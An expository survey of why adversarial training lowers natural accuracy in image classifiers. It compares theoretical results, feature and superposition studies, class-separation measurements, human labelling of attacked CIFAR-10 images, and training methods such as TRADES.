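Robust self-training removes the conflict without more labels. A model trained in the ordinary way labels a large set of new inputs. A second model then trains on all the data, with a penalty for departing from those labels and another for changing its output under attack. In the example, the second model must keep w₁ + w₂ = 2, but the penalty for moving the second weight is ten times the penalty for moving the first, so most of the change goes to the first. Assuming unlimited unlabelled inputs, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that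 for noise-free linear regression, the second model never has a higher natural error than the first and its robust error equals its natural error.

Nobody has proved the same for neural networks, whose training favours some solutions over others in ways that are harder to state than "smallest weights". But Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 reduced natural accuracy less as they increased the number of labelled images. If the loss came only from an inherent conflict between natural and robust accuracy, adding images should not have reduced it.

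### When more data widens the gap

More data does not always help. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) compare ordinary and adversarial training of a linear classifier on Gaussian features with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Their loss is the negative of the correct label's score, so it measures the average score rather than the error rate. They limit each weight to between −W and W.

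As in the earlier Gaussian examples, adversarial training should drop any feature weaker than ε, but here a feature's strength is the average of its value times the label over the training data. Suppose μ is smaller than ε. In a small sample, the average may exceed ε by chance, and the learner then keeps a feature that is useful on unaltered inputs. In a larger sample, the average is close to μ, so the learner drops the feature. The gap in natural loss between the two training methods therefore widens as data accumulate and never closes.

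If μ is larger than ε, the gap first widens and then closes as training examples are added, because ordinary training needs fewer examples than adversarial training to learn a feature's direction. With μ = 1, σ = 2 and ε = 0.9, the gap widens until about 24 examples. As ε approaches μ, the number of examples needed before the gap starts to close grows without limit.

Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, found a similar effect in ordinary classification error. In one example, ten locations along a line each have a positive point at height μ and a negative point at height −μ. The classifier sets a boundary height at each location, with a default of zero, which separates the two points. If the attack budget exceeds 2μ, the distance between the points, the classifier can protect a positive training point only by lowering the boundary there so far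 that it misclassifies the negative point below. Each new location in the training set therefore adds an error. Natural error is 5% after one training example, averages about 33% after ten, and approaches 50% as more are added.

In these proofs, more data does permanent harm only when the budget exceeds the signal, a condition that the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues also depends on. A simulation by Min and colleagues suggests that the harm can begin at a smaller budget. The natural loss of a support vector machine rose with more data at a budget of 0.7, although the feature means were 1.

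The formula for the trained weights in both papers wrongly gives a weight of −W to a feature whose average lies between 0 and ε, although a weight of zero has a lower worst-case loss. Correcting this halves the gap that Chen and colleagues derive for infinite data when ε is larger than μ, but the gap still grows. The correction also removes Min and colleagues' result, for the same loss, that natural loss falls, rises and falls again as data accumulate when ε is just below μ. However, their simulations with classification error show a rise followed by a fall at such values of ε.

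### Classifiers that are too simple

Even with unlimited data, a learner can fail if no classifier of the permitted kind is both accurate and robust. In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed a task where this happens to linear classifiers. Every feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label with probability 0.51. With 40,000 features, the sign of their sum is correct about 99.997% of the time. But the sum is typically only about 800 from zero, and an attacker who can change each feature by 0.5 can move it by 20,000. A classifier that uses a single feature resists this attack but is only 51% accurate.

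Nakkiran proved that every classifier that simply adds up some subset of the features satisfies

$$\text{robust error} + (\text{natural error})^{\gamma} \ge 1$$

for some positive constant γ. A natural error near zero therefore forces a robust error near 100%. Rounding each input to +1 or −1 before adding removes the conflict, as thresholding did in the model of Schmidt and colleagues, and gives 99.997% accuracy with or without an attacker. Rounding would not rescue the example from Tsipras and colleagues, because its weak features are continuous and the attack leaves no trace to round away.

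Nakkiran also gave a construction in which robustness requires far more complexity than one extra rounding step. The input contains n bits and one extra number. The label is a function g of the bits, and computing g noticeably better than by guessing takes exponential time. The extra number is ε when the label is 1 and 0 when the label is 0, so a fast classifier can reach 100% natural accuracy by reading it. The attacker can erase this number, so a robust classifier has to compute g from the bits. An exponential-time classifier can do this and reach 100% natural and robust accuracy, but any much faster classifier has a robust accuracy of about 50%.

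Nakkiran distinguishes this explanation from a shortage of data or of computing power during training. For computing power, he cites work by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues on a task that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn robustly.

Raghunathan and colleagues doubt that limited capacity is the main cause in practice, because networks can fit random labels and attacked training images. This is good evidence that the first construction doesn't describe modern networks. It is weaker evidence against the second, because a network could memorise the labels of 50,000 images and their perturbed versions without being able to compute a function that classifies new images robustly.

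### What unrestricted classifiers can achieve

Morris and colleagues removed the limit on complexity altogether. Their bound from the previous section, of order √ε in general and ε for a smooth Bayes boundary, applies to the Hausdorff distance between the optimal robust classifier and the Bayes classifier. Let A be the set of inputs that one classifier labels positive and B the corresponding set for the other. Then

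$$d_H(A,B) = \max\Big\{\sup_{x\in A} d(x,B),\ \sup_{x\in B} d(x,A)\Big\}$$

where d(x, B) is the distance from x to the nearest point of B. It is the farthest that anyone would have to travel from a point in one set to reach the other. The theorem applies this within a bounded region of the input space.

The Hausdorff distance can differ greatly from the difference in error rate. A tiny mislabelled pocket far from the rest of its class makes the distance large, even if almost no images fall inside it. A small shift of the boundary through a densely populated region keeps the distance small but changes the labels of many images. Near the Bayes boundary, however, both labels are almost equally likely, so changing them reduces accuracy only slightly. Under the theorem's assumptions, a small boundary shift of order ε raises natural error by at most order ε², which agrees with the bound that Mousavi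 Hosseini and colleagues found for Gaussian classes.

These rates are of little use for photographs at the usual budget. In the smooth case, the constant in front of ε grows in proportion to d. For CIFAR-10, d times ε is 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96, but two images can be at most 1 apart in the L-infinity norm. The bound is therefore informative only if the rest of the constant is below about 0.01, and nobody has estimated it for photographs.

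Morris and colleagues also proved a version for finite training sets, and its data requirement is far worse. The training points must be dense enough to fall in every small ball of the input space. For a smooth boundary the radius of these balls is of order ε², which takes a number of examples of order

$$n \approx \varepsilon^{-2d}$$

With ε = 0.031 and d = 3,072, the required number of training images, n, is about 10^9,200. Only about 10^7,400 different images of CIFAR-10's size exist, and the training set has 50,000. If the boundary is allowed to have corners, the exponent falls to 3d/2 and n to about 10^6,900, but only the weaker √ε guarantee holds.

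The theorem proves that this requirement is sufficient, but not that it is necessary. The requirement is much larger than the √d of Schmidt and colleagues because their learner knows that the classes are Gaussian and has to estimate only one mean vector, whereas Morris and colleagues allow classes of almost any shape. Photographs presumably lie between the two, with far more structure than the second theorem assumes. The finite-data theorem also requires both classes to have positive density throughout the region, which means that every input could belong to either class. This is not true of photographs of cats and trucks.

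### Changing what counts as robust

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, locate the problem in the training objective. They describe the data by p(y|x), the true probability of each label y for an input x, and the model by its own probabilities q(y|x). In their formulation, the usual robust error is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x'} \text{KL}\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,q(y|x')\big)\Big]$$

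where x′ ranges over the inputs within the budget and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal. To lower this error, the model has to give every nearby input x′ the probabilities that are correct for x. If the true probabilities change between x and x′, the two demands conflict. Even a model that reproduces the true probabilities everywhere has a positive robust error, and some other, smoother model usually has a lower one.

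Pang and colleagues replace p(y|x) with p(y|x′) and call the result the self-consistent robust error, or SCORE:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x'} \text{KL}\big(p(y|x')\,\|\,q(y|x')\big)\Big]$$

SCORE measures the model's error at each nearby input against that input's own true class probabilities. A model that outputs the true probabilities has a SCORE of zero, so the most accurate model is also the most robust by this definition.

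An obvious objection is that SCORE measures something different from the usual robust error. In the striped example of Zhang and colleagues, an attacker can always move a number from a negative stripe to a positive one. The usual definition counts the answer "positive" as an error because the original number was negative, while SCORE counts it as correct because the new number is positive. The Bayes classifier's robust error therefore falls from 100% to zero, although its behaviour doesn't change. The attack still works against someone who needs the original label, such as the operator of a spam filter.

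Which definition is appropriate depends on whether perturbations within the budget change the right answer. The definitions differ only to the extent that they do. Pang and colleagues proved, for error measures that satisfy the triangle inequality, that

$$|R_{\text{usual}} - C| \;\le\; R_{\text{SCORE}} \;\le\; R_{\text{usual}} + C$$

where C is the average of the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget. If C is zero, the two errors are equal and the new definition resolves nothing. Because a budget of 8/255 should leave the true label unchanged, C is probably small for most photographs. It may be larger for ambiguous ones, where a slight change makes one label somewhat more likely.

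*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* draws a related distinction in its appendix between being correct at every nearby point and giving a constant answer around a correctly classified point. It notes that the first is harder to achieve when labels are uncertain. Constancy alone would be worthless, since a classifier that always predicts the same class is constant everywhere.

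Nobody knows the true probabilities for photographs, so Pang and colleagues could not minimise SCORE directly. They used the inequality to justify minimising a version of the usual error instead, though not all the way to zero. In a one-dimensional simulation where C was about 0.12, SCORE fell with the usual error until the usual error reached about 0.12. SCORE then began to rise because the model had become smoother than the true probabilities. They tested their image classifiers with AutoAttack, which compares each answer with the original label, so the redefinition cannot change the score. Any improvement in those tests is therefore an improvement under the usual definition and must come from better training.

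Wang and colleagues propose a milder change of target, an objective that encourages a network's internal representation to move in proportion to the perturbation as long as the final label stays the same. The definition of robust accuracy therefore does not change.

### The premises side by side

The two groups of theorems are consistent with each other because they have different premises. The first three rows of the table are impossibility results from the previous section.

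| Result | Is one classifier best, or nearly best, on both measures? | Training data | Classifiers allowed | Source of the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues | No | Unlimited | Any | The budget can reverse the weak features, and the strong one is sometimes wrong |
| Zhang and colleagues, stripes | No | Unlimited | Any | The budget is as wide as the stripes |
| Dobriban and colleagues, unequal classes | No | Unlimited | Any | The attack gives class proportions more influence |
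| Schmidt and colleagues | Yes | Limited | Any | Too few examples for robust accuracy; natural accuracy does not suffer |
| Raghunathan and colleagues | Yes | Limited | Linear, with the smallest weights that fit | The learner's preference for small weights does not match the test error |
| Chen and colleagues | Only if the budget is below the signal | Any amount | Linear | Training drops features that the attacker can reverse |
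| Min and colleagues, ten locations | No, if the budget exceeds the distance between classes | Any amount | A separate boundary height at each location | Protecting one point misclassifies its neighbour |
| Nakkiran | Yes | Unlimited | Linear, or fast to compute | Simple classifiers depend on signals that the attacker can erase |
| Morris and colleagues | Nearly, at small budgets | Unlimited, or of order ε^(−2d) | Any | The budget shifts the best boundary slightly |
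| Pang and colleagues | Yes, under the new definition | Unlimited | Any | The usual objective demands constant answers where the truth varies |

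## Experiments and measurements that test the proposed causes

To test which of these premises hold for photographs, researchers have looked for features that an attacker can reverse, measured the distance between images with different labels, asked people to classify attacked images, and varied the size of the network. Most of this work concerns low robust accuracy, and the causes of low robust accuracy do not necessarily explain the loss of natural accuracy. Fewer experiments measure both.

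### Non-robust features

The trade-off in the example from Tsipras and colleagues depends on non-robust features. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for such features in photographs. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a score for furriness. With labels of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if its value times the label is positive on average. It is robust if that average stays positive under the worst perturbation of each image:

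$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Nobody can list all the features of a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter to build a new version of the CIFAR-10 training set:

1. They took a training image, say of a dog, and recorded the activations in the network's last hidden layer, from which it computes the class scores.
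2. They picked another training image at random, say of a truck, and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 gradient steps until it produced nearly the same activations.
3. They labelled the result "dog" and added it to the new training set.

The new image shares the dog image's features that the robust network uses. Its other features come from the truck image and do not help predict the label, because the starting image was chosen at random. Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on these images with standard training and tested it on the original test set. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard-trained network in place of the robust one.

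The attacks had L2 budgets of 0.25 and 0.5, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. A budget of 0.5 is enough to change every colour value by about 2.3/255.

| Training | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy, budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, images from the robust filter | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
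| Ordinary, images from the ordinary filter | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training produced a fairly robust network when the training images contained mainly robust features. Vulnerability therefore depends on the data as well as the training method.

The table is weaker evidence about natural accuracy. The network trained on robustly filtered images lost 9.9 points compared with ordinary training, but the control lost 7.6 points even though its filter kept the non-robust features. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from the filtering procedure, and only about 2.3 points from the missing features.

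Ilyas and colleagues built a second dataset to test whether non-robust features are enough for classification. They chose a target class for each training image, perturbed the image within an L2 budget of 0.5 so that an ordinary network would assign it to that class, and relabelled it as that class. To a person, the images look almost unchanged and the labels look wrong. Yet when the target classes were random, a new network trained on this dataset correctly classified 63.3% of the original CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 10% for guessing. On Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine groups of animals, accuracy was 87.9%.

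With random targets, the perturbations might slightly strengthen the visible features of the target class. Gabriel Goh found that this leakage could account for a small amount of accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues also tried giving each image the label of the next class, so that every dog was labeled "frog". A network that learned from visible features would call the dogs in the test set frogs and get nearly every image wrong. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on Restricted ImageNet, so the network must have relied heavily on the perturbations.

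Perturbations computed against one network therefore contain patterns that help another network classify ordinary photographs. Removing these patterns could lower natural accuracy, but not necessarily, because robust features might supply the same information. Ilyas and colleagues describe data on which ordinary training finds an accurate but non-robust classifier, even though another classifier has perfect natural and robust accuracy. They also accept that adversarial examples can have other causes. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a network cannot learn to classify ordinary images.

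Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, dispute that non-robust features are useful in general. They trained networks on images filtered to keep either robust or non-robust features. The training methods were supervised classification and three that learn without labels: contrastive learning (matching altered copies of the same image), filling in masked patches, and removing noise with a diffusion model. They divided each classifier's accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with the original images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio among the four methods was 0.791 with robust features and 0.307 with non-robust ones.

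Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the ratio for non-robust features was 0.074 with contrastive learning but 0.645 with supervised learning. This bears more on what the features are than on the trade-off, because natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 itself measures supervised classification.

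Li and colleagues also tested the robustly filtered data with AutoAttack. A network trained on it kept 18.9% accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5, not far below the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues measured. At an L-infinity budget of 4/255, accuracy was 12.4% in one test. The robustness from the data alone is therefore real but small, and they infer that the model and its training also contribute to vulnerability.

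### Superposition

A more recent account attributes the problem to the network's internal representation. A layer with 20 neurons can keep at most 20 features fully separate, each as a direction at right angles to the others. If only a few features are present in any one input, the layer can represent many more than 20 by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Overlapping features interfere with each other, so activating one slightly activates others. Suppose a feature overlaps by 0.05 with each of 100 others. An attacker who activates each of those 100 by 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5 to the first feature's activation, although ordinary images would rarely activate them all together.

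Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this account with small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer in the data increased superposition, and the networks generally became more vulnerable. Adversarial training also reduced superposition, so superposition and robustness affect each other, at least in networks of this kind.

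For real classifiers, they could test only whether robustness affects superposition, not the reverse. They compared versions of ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, trained on ImageNet photographs with L2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. Superposition cannot be measured directly in such a network, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds the first one's activations from a few features at a time. Its reconstructions were better for the more robust networks, which suggests less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but they had no way to change superposition in these networks and observe the effect on robustness.

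Superposition offers another explanation for why a network can learn from the mislabelled dataset. A perturbation activates many features that interfere with the target class, and those features are useful in their own right. Superposition may also explain why natural accuracy falls. It lets a network behave like a larger one, so reducing it would reduce the network's effective capacity. Gorton and Lewis did not test this last step.

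Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, forced superposition on a network by narrowing the layer before its class scores. In a linear network with input weights W and a direction w for each class, the L2 perturbation that most favours class k over class j is proportional to

$$W^\top (w_k - w_j)$$

PGD found perturbations that had a cosine similarity with this prediction of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Stevinson and colleagues also found the predicted structure in image classifiers with a narrowed layer. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

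Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connected superposition with non-robust features by training a small network on 30 strong features, with values up to 6, and 70 weak ones, with values up to 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features in all four settings tested, while ordinary training kept all 100 features in two of them. The attack budget was a tenth of the average input's length, or roughly 1, which is several times the largest value of a weak feature. The result therefore matches the Gaussian proofs, in which adversarial training discards features smaller than the budget. The experiment did not measure how many such features photographs contain.

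### Distances between classes

In the striped example of Zhang and colleagues, the two accuracies conflict because differently labelled inputs lie within 2ε of each other. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether this happens in four image datasets, including SVHN, which consists of photographs of house numbers. They measured the L-infinity distance from every training and test image to the nearest training image with a different label.

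| Dataset | Usual budget ε | 2ε | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Yang and colleagues excluded a few duplicates with conflicting labels and a few very noisy images, three of 73,257 in SVHN. The closest differently labelled training images in CIFAR-10 differ by about 54/255 in at least one colour value. An attacker who moves both images towards each other can reduce that difference by only 16/255.

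"A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness" proved that if the classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the class with the nearest member has perfect natural and robust accuracy for any perturbation budget below r. A perturbed image is less than r from its original, which belongs to the correct class, and more than r from every member of any other class. The images in the datasets the paper measured are separated in this way, so class overlap does not force a trade-off on them.

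Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off in image classification is not intrinsic, but their measurements don't establish this. They measured distances among tens of thousands of images, whereas the impossibility proofs concern the whole distribution that the images come from. They acknowledge this difference, but argue that any closer pairs of images must be too rare to matter in the test sets.

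The result also does not establish whether a network can learn such a classifier. The classifier in the proof uses every possible member of each class. With only a training set, the rule becomes ordinary nearest-neighbour classification, and the measured distance between classes does not guarantee that a test photograph of a cat is closer to a training cat than to a training ship.

*Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) shows that robust learning can require more data than ordinary learning even when a linear classifier can separate the classes with a margin. The number of examples needed for natural accuracy does not depend on the number of features, but for some of these distributions the number needed for robust accuracy grows with it. The measurements of Yang and colleagues therefore count against class overlap as the explanation, but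 they do not rule out a shortage of data.

### Images that no longer fit their labels

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested whether perturbations of up to 8/255 leave the correct labels of CIFAR-10 images unchanged. Their best network had 93.68% natural accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked test images that this network misclassified, and rated their confidence in each answer as low or high.

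Human participants correctly classified about 64% of the attacked images that the network got wrong, and GPT-4 correctly classified 44%. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would correctly classify all 7,371 attacked images that the network got right, and calculated an average human accuracy of 90.46% over the whole attacked test set. This is close to the limit they had estimated separately from scaling laws.

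Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four classifiers classified it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, had become invalid, which is lower than the human error of about 10%. Some of the invalid images no longer showed any clear object. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, for instance because a horse now looked like a deer.

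A classifier that agreed with people on every image would get these 727 invalid images wrong, so its robust accuracy could not exceed 92.7%. To score higher, a classifier would have to recover the original labels from traces that people do not use. The network scored 19 points below this ceiling, and invalid images made up only 28% of its errors. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the invalid images from the test, its robust accuracy rose to 79.49%.

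The estimate of the ceiling is rough because it relies on only three people from one research team. They also misclassified more than a tenth of the same images without any attack, so the attack did not cause all of their errors. The images were unusually difficult, and the network misclassified 632 of them even when they were unaltered. But AutoAttack designed its perturbations to mislead the network. An attack designed to mislead people might make more images invalid, including some of the 7,371 that nobody checked.

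A change of 8/255 can turn a CIFAR-10 photograph of a horse into something that people call a deer, even though no deer photograph in the dataset lies within 16/255 of a horse photograph. This weakens the inference drawn from class separation. If the altered picture could pass for a real photograph, the classes are closer together in the full distribution than in the dataset.

Invalid images might also reduce natural accuracy. Adversarial training keeps a horse picture's original label even if the attack makes it look like a deer, so it may train a network to label some deer-like pictures as horses. Bartoldson and colleagues have preliminary evidence that attacks during training create invalid images, but they did not measure the effect on natural accuracy.

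### Network size and overfitting

If networks are too small to be both accurate and robust, enlarging them should reduce the loss of natural accuracy. Yang and colleagues trained a smaller and a larger convolutional network on MNIST with TRADES, whose weight β sets how strongly training penalizes outputs that change under attack. They measured robust accuracy with ten steps of PGD at a budget of 0.1.

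| Training | Smaller network: natural | Smaller network: robust | Larger network: natural | Larger network: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.20% | 59.83% | 99.51% | 86.01% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 99.26% | 96.60% | 99.58% | 98.10% |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 98.96% | 96.66% | 99.57% | 98.54% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 97.54% | 93.68% | 99.59% | 98.73% |

With a penalty weight of β = 6, the smaller network lost 1.7 points of natural accuracy compared with ordinary training, while the larger one lost none. The smaller network was only 97.5% accurate even on its unaltered training images, so it could not fully fit the training data under such a strong penalty. This is what we would expect if limited capacity contributes to the trade-off.

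Mądry and colleagues saw a similar effect on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training lowered the natural accuracy of a narrow network from 92.7% to 79.4%, a loss of 13.3 points. In a network with layers ten times as wide, the loss was 7.9 points. The wider network also had higher robust accuracy under the same attack, at 45.8% compared with 43.7%.

Capacity does not explain the rest of the loss on CIFAR-10, at least in the simple sense that the network is too small to fit the data. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained network correctly classified 99.8% of unaltered training images but only 83.5% of unaltered test images. Under attack, its accuracy was 93.5% on training images and 43.5% on test images. After ordinary training, natural accuracy was 100% on training images and 93.8% on test images. Almost all of the missing natural accuracy is therefore a failure to generalise, as the explanations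 based on limited data predict.

Part of this failure develops late in training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that beyond a certain point, further training keeps raising robust accuracy on the training images but lowers it on test images. They observed this robust overfitting on SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with both L-infinity and L2 budgets. Ordinary training of large networks seldom harms natural accuracy as much. They also tried several standard remedies, including regularisation and data augmentation, but none on its own was significantly better than early stopping, which ends training before the decline.

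Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* that some large networks can fit attacked training data almost perfectly and still be robust on new data, if the data are well separated and of good quality and the perturbation budget is suitable.

Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and is a common way to reduce overfitting.

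| Dataset and method | Natural accuracy without dropout | Natural accuracy with dropout | Robust accuracy without dropout | Robust accuracy with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, adversarial training | 91.68% | 93.05% | 54.17% | 57.90% |
| SVHN, TRADES, β = 6 | 91.83% | 93.46% | 58.12% | 63.24% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 83.51% | 85.20% | 43.51% | 43.07% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES, β = 6 | 84.46% | 84.69% | 48.58% | 52.32% |

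Both accuracies rose in three of the four cases, without new data or a larger network. The original networks in those cases were therefore inside the frontier, and some of their apparent trade-off came from poor training. The high accuracy on attacked training images suggests that the CIFAR-10 networks had already overfitted, so early stopping might have produced some of the same gain in robust accuracy. Ten-step PGD is also a fairly weak test, and the gains could be smaller under AutoAttack.

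### Budget size and excessive margins

Natural accuracy falls as the training budget grows, as it did in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Tsipras and colleagues. A Gaussian model from Ilyas and colleagues offers one mechanism. Their classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance. Training against an L2 attacker learns the correct means but replaces each variance σ² with

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2 + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\sigma^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}\sigma^4}$$

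where 1/λ is zero without an attacker and increases with the budget. Take two independent features with the same mean and variances of 0.01 and 1. Ordinary training gives the first feature 100 times the weight of the second. With 1/λ = 0.1, the learned variances are about 0.14 and 1.19, and the first feature has only about nine times the weight. The classifier makes less use of its most reliable evidence, which lowers natural accuracy.

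Adversarial training may also make a network more resistant to input changes than the perturbation budget requires. In *Helper-based Adversarial Training*, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021) proposed that it creates excessive margins by pushing the decision boundary too far from some images in certain directions. The boundary then cuts into regions that belong to other classes, which lowers natural accuracy without improving robustness.

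Some measurements by Yang and colleagues fit this idea. They estimated how much each network's output could change within the perturbation budget, relative to the size of the perturbation. On Restricted ImageNet, raising β from 3 to 6 lowered this sensitivity from 397 to 201. Natural accuracy fell from 90.75% to 88.92%, while robust accuracy barely changed, from 82.28% to 82.13%. However, sensitivity is only an indirect measure of the margin. On CIFAR-10, the same change in β also raised robust accuracy by 2 points while lowering natural accuracy by 1.1.

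### The dimension of each class

Salvatore and colleagues looked for a geometric cause. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all possible inputs to which the network assigns that class with a probability above 0.9. Most of these inputs are not photographs of anything. To sample the set, they started from random noise and changed it by gradient ascent until the probability passed 0.9. They then estimated the number of dimensions over which the samples spread with the participation ratio,

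$$\frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where λⱼ is the variance of the samples along the j-th principal direction. For CIFAR-10 images, the ratio is 1 if all the variation lies in a single direction and 3,072 if it is equal in every direction.

The participation ratio estimates how many dimensions a set of images spans. It is about 10 for photographs of one CIFAR-10 class, but was about 3,060 for the set of images that an ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10 assigns to each class. Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set with so many dimensions almost fills the space of images, so every photograph lies close to the set for every wrong class. In their simplified model, the squared distance from a random point to a set falls from about 500 to about 50 as the set's number of dimensions rises to 3,072.

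Across 18 networks from RobustBench, the dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, to about 250 for the most robust networks. A few samples from the most robust networks' lowest-dimensional classes looked like horses, dogs or deer, while samples from the other networks looked like noise. A smaller set of networks trained on ImageNet showed the same correlation.

The correlation does not establish that high dimension causes low robust accuracy. The 18 networks differ in training method, data and architecture, and none was trained to have a particular dimension. Adversarial training could lower the dimension and raise robust accuracy without the first change causing the second.

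The threshold of 0.9 could also produce part of the correlation. Robust networks typically give the correct class of a test image a probability of only 60% to 70%, while ordinary networks often give it 95% or more. The threshold therefore selects unusually confident outputs from a robust network but typical ones from an ordinary network. Matching the threshold to each network's usual confidence would make the comparison fairer.

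The sampling method also links the measured dimension to robust accuracy. Gradient ascent starts from random noise, which varies almost equally in all 3,072 directions. If a tiny change pushes the probability above 0.9, the samples are still essentially noise and have nearly the dimension of noise. If the network resists small changes, gradient ascent has to alter the noise much more, so the samples can share a common structure. The measured dimension may therefore partly reflect how easily small changes affect the network's output, which is close to what robust accuracy measures.

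Salvatore and colleagues compared dimension only with robust accuracy, so the geometric account is untested as an explanation of lost natural accuracy. Their selection of networks suggests that a low dimension need not reduce natural accuracy much. The most robust network in the set, which Bartoldson and colleagues used in their human study, has a natural accuracy only 1.1 points below that of the ordinary network.

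## Comparisons of training methods meant to reduce the loss

Several of these explanations suggest a remedy that changes only the training. For example, if excessive margins lower natural accuracy, training could use weaker attacks on some images. Some of these changes raise both accuracies, while others raise one and lower the other.

### The TRADES penalty

TRADES, the objective of Zhang and colleagues, has one term for natural error and one for boundary error:

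$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\text{CE}\big(p(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \text{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\Big]$$

Here p(x) is the network's class probabilities for the unaltered image, and p(x′) is its class probabilities for a perturbed copy. CE is the cross-entropy loss. The second term is the largest change in the output that an attacker can cause, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and β sets its weight. When β = 0, the objective is the same as in ordinary training.

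Consider two networks and an image with two possible labels. Network A gives the correct label a probability of 90% without an attack and 60% under attack, while network B gives it 70% and 60%. At β = 1 the total loss is 0.33 for A and 0.38 for B, so training favours A. At β = 6 the totals are 1.46 and 0.49, so training favours B, even though B gives the correct label a lower probability on the unaltered image and the same probability under attack.

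The penalty doesn't depend on the label, so it also favors a network that gives the same wrong answer with and without an attack, a weakness that Wang and colleagues point out. MART, a later objective, multiplies the penalty by one minus the probability that the network assigns to the correct label, which gives more weight to images where that probability is low.

In many experiments, raising the weight β lowers natural accuracy and raises robust accuracy. *Adversarial Fine-tune with Dynamically Regulated Adversary* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) lists CIFAR-10 results in which raising β from 1 to 6 lowered natural accuracy from 86.6% to 81.2% and raised robust accuracy under PGD from 44.3% to 53.5%. The paper also reports that even very small weights did not guarantee the natural accuracy of ordinary training.

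The exchange of natural accuracy for robust accuracy can stop well before β reaches 6. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) varied β for a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. They trained it on CIFAR-10 with 50 million synthetic images and tested it with AutoAttack.

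| Measure | β = 2 | β = 3 | β = 4 | β = 5 | β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural accuracy | 95.21% | 94.35% | 94.07% | 93.39% | 93.07% |
| Robust accuracy | 71.22% | 71.31% | 71.06% | 70.98% | 70.69% |

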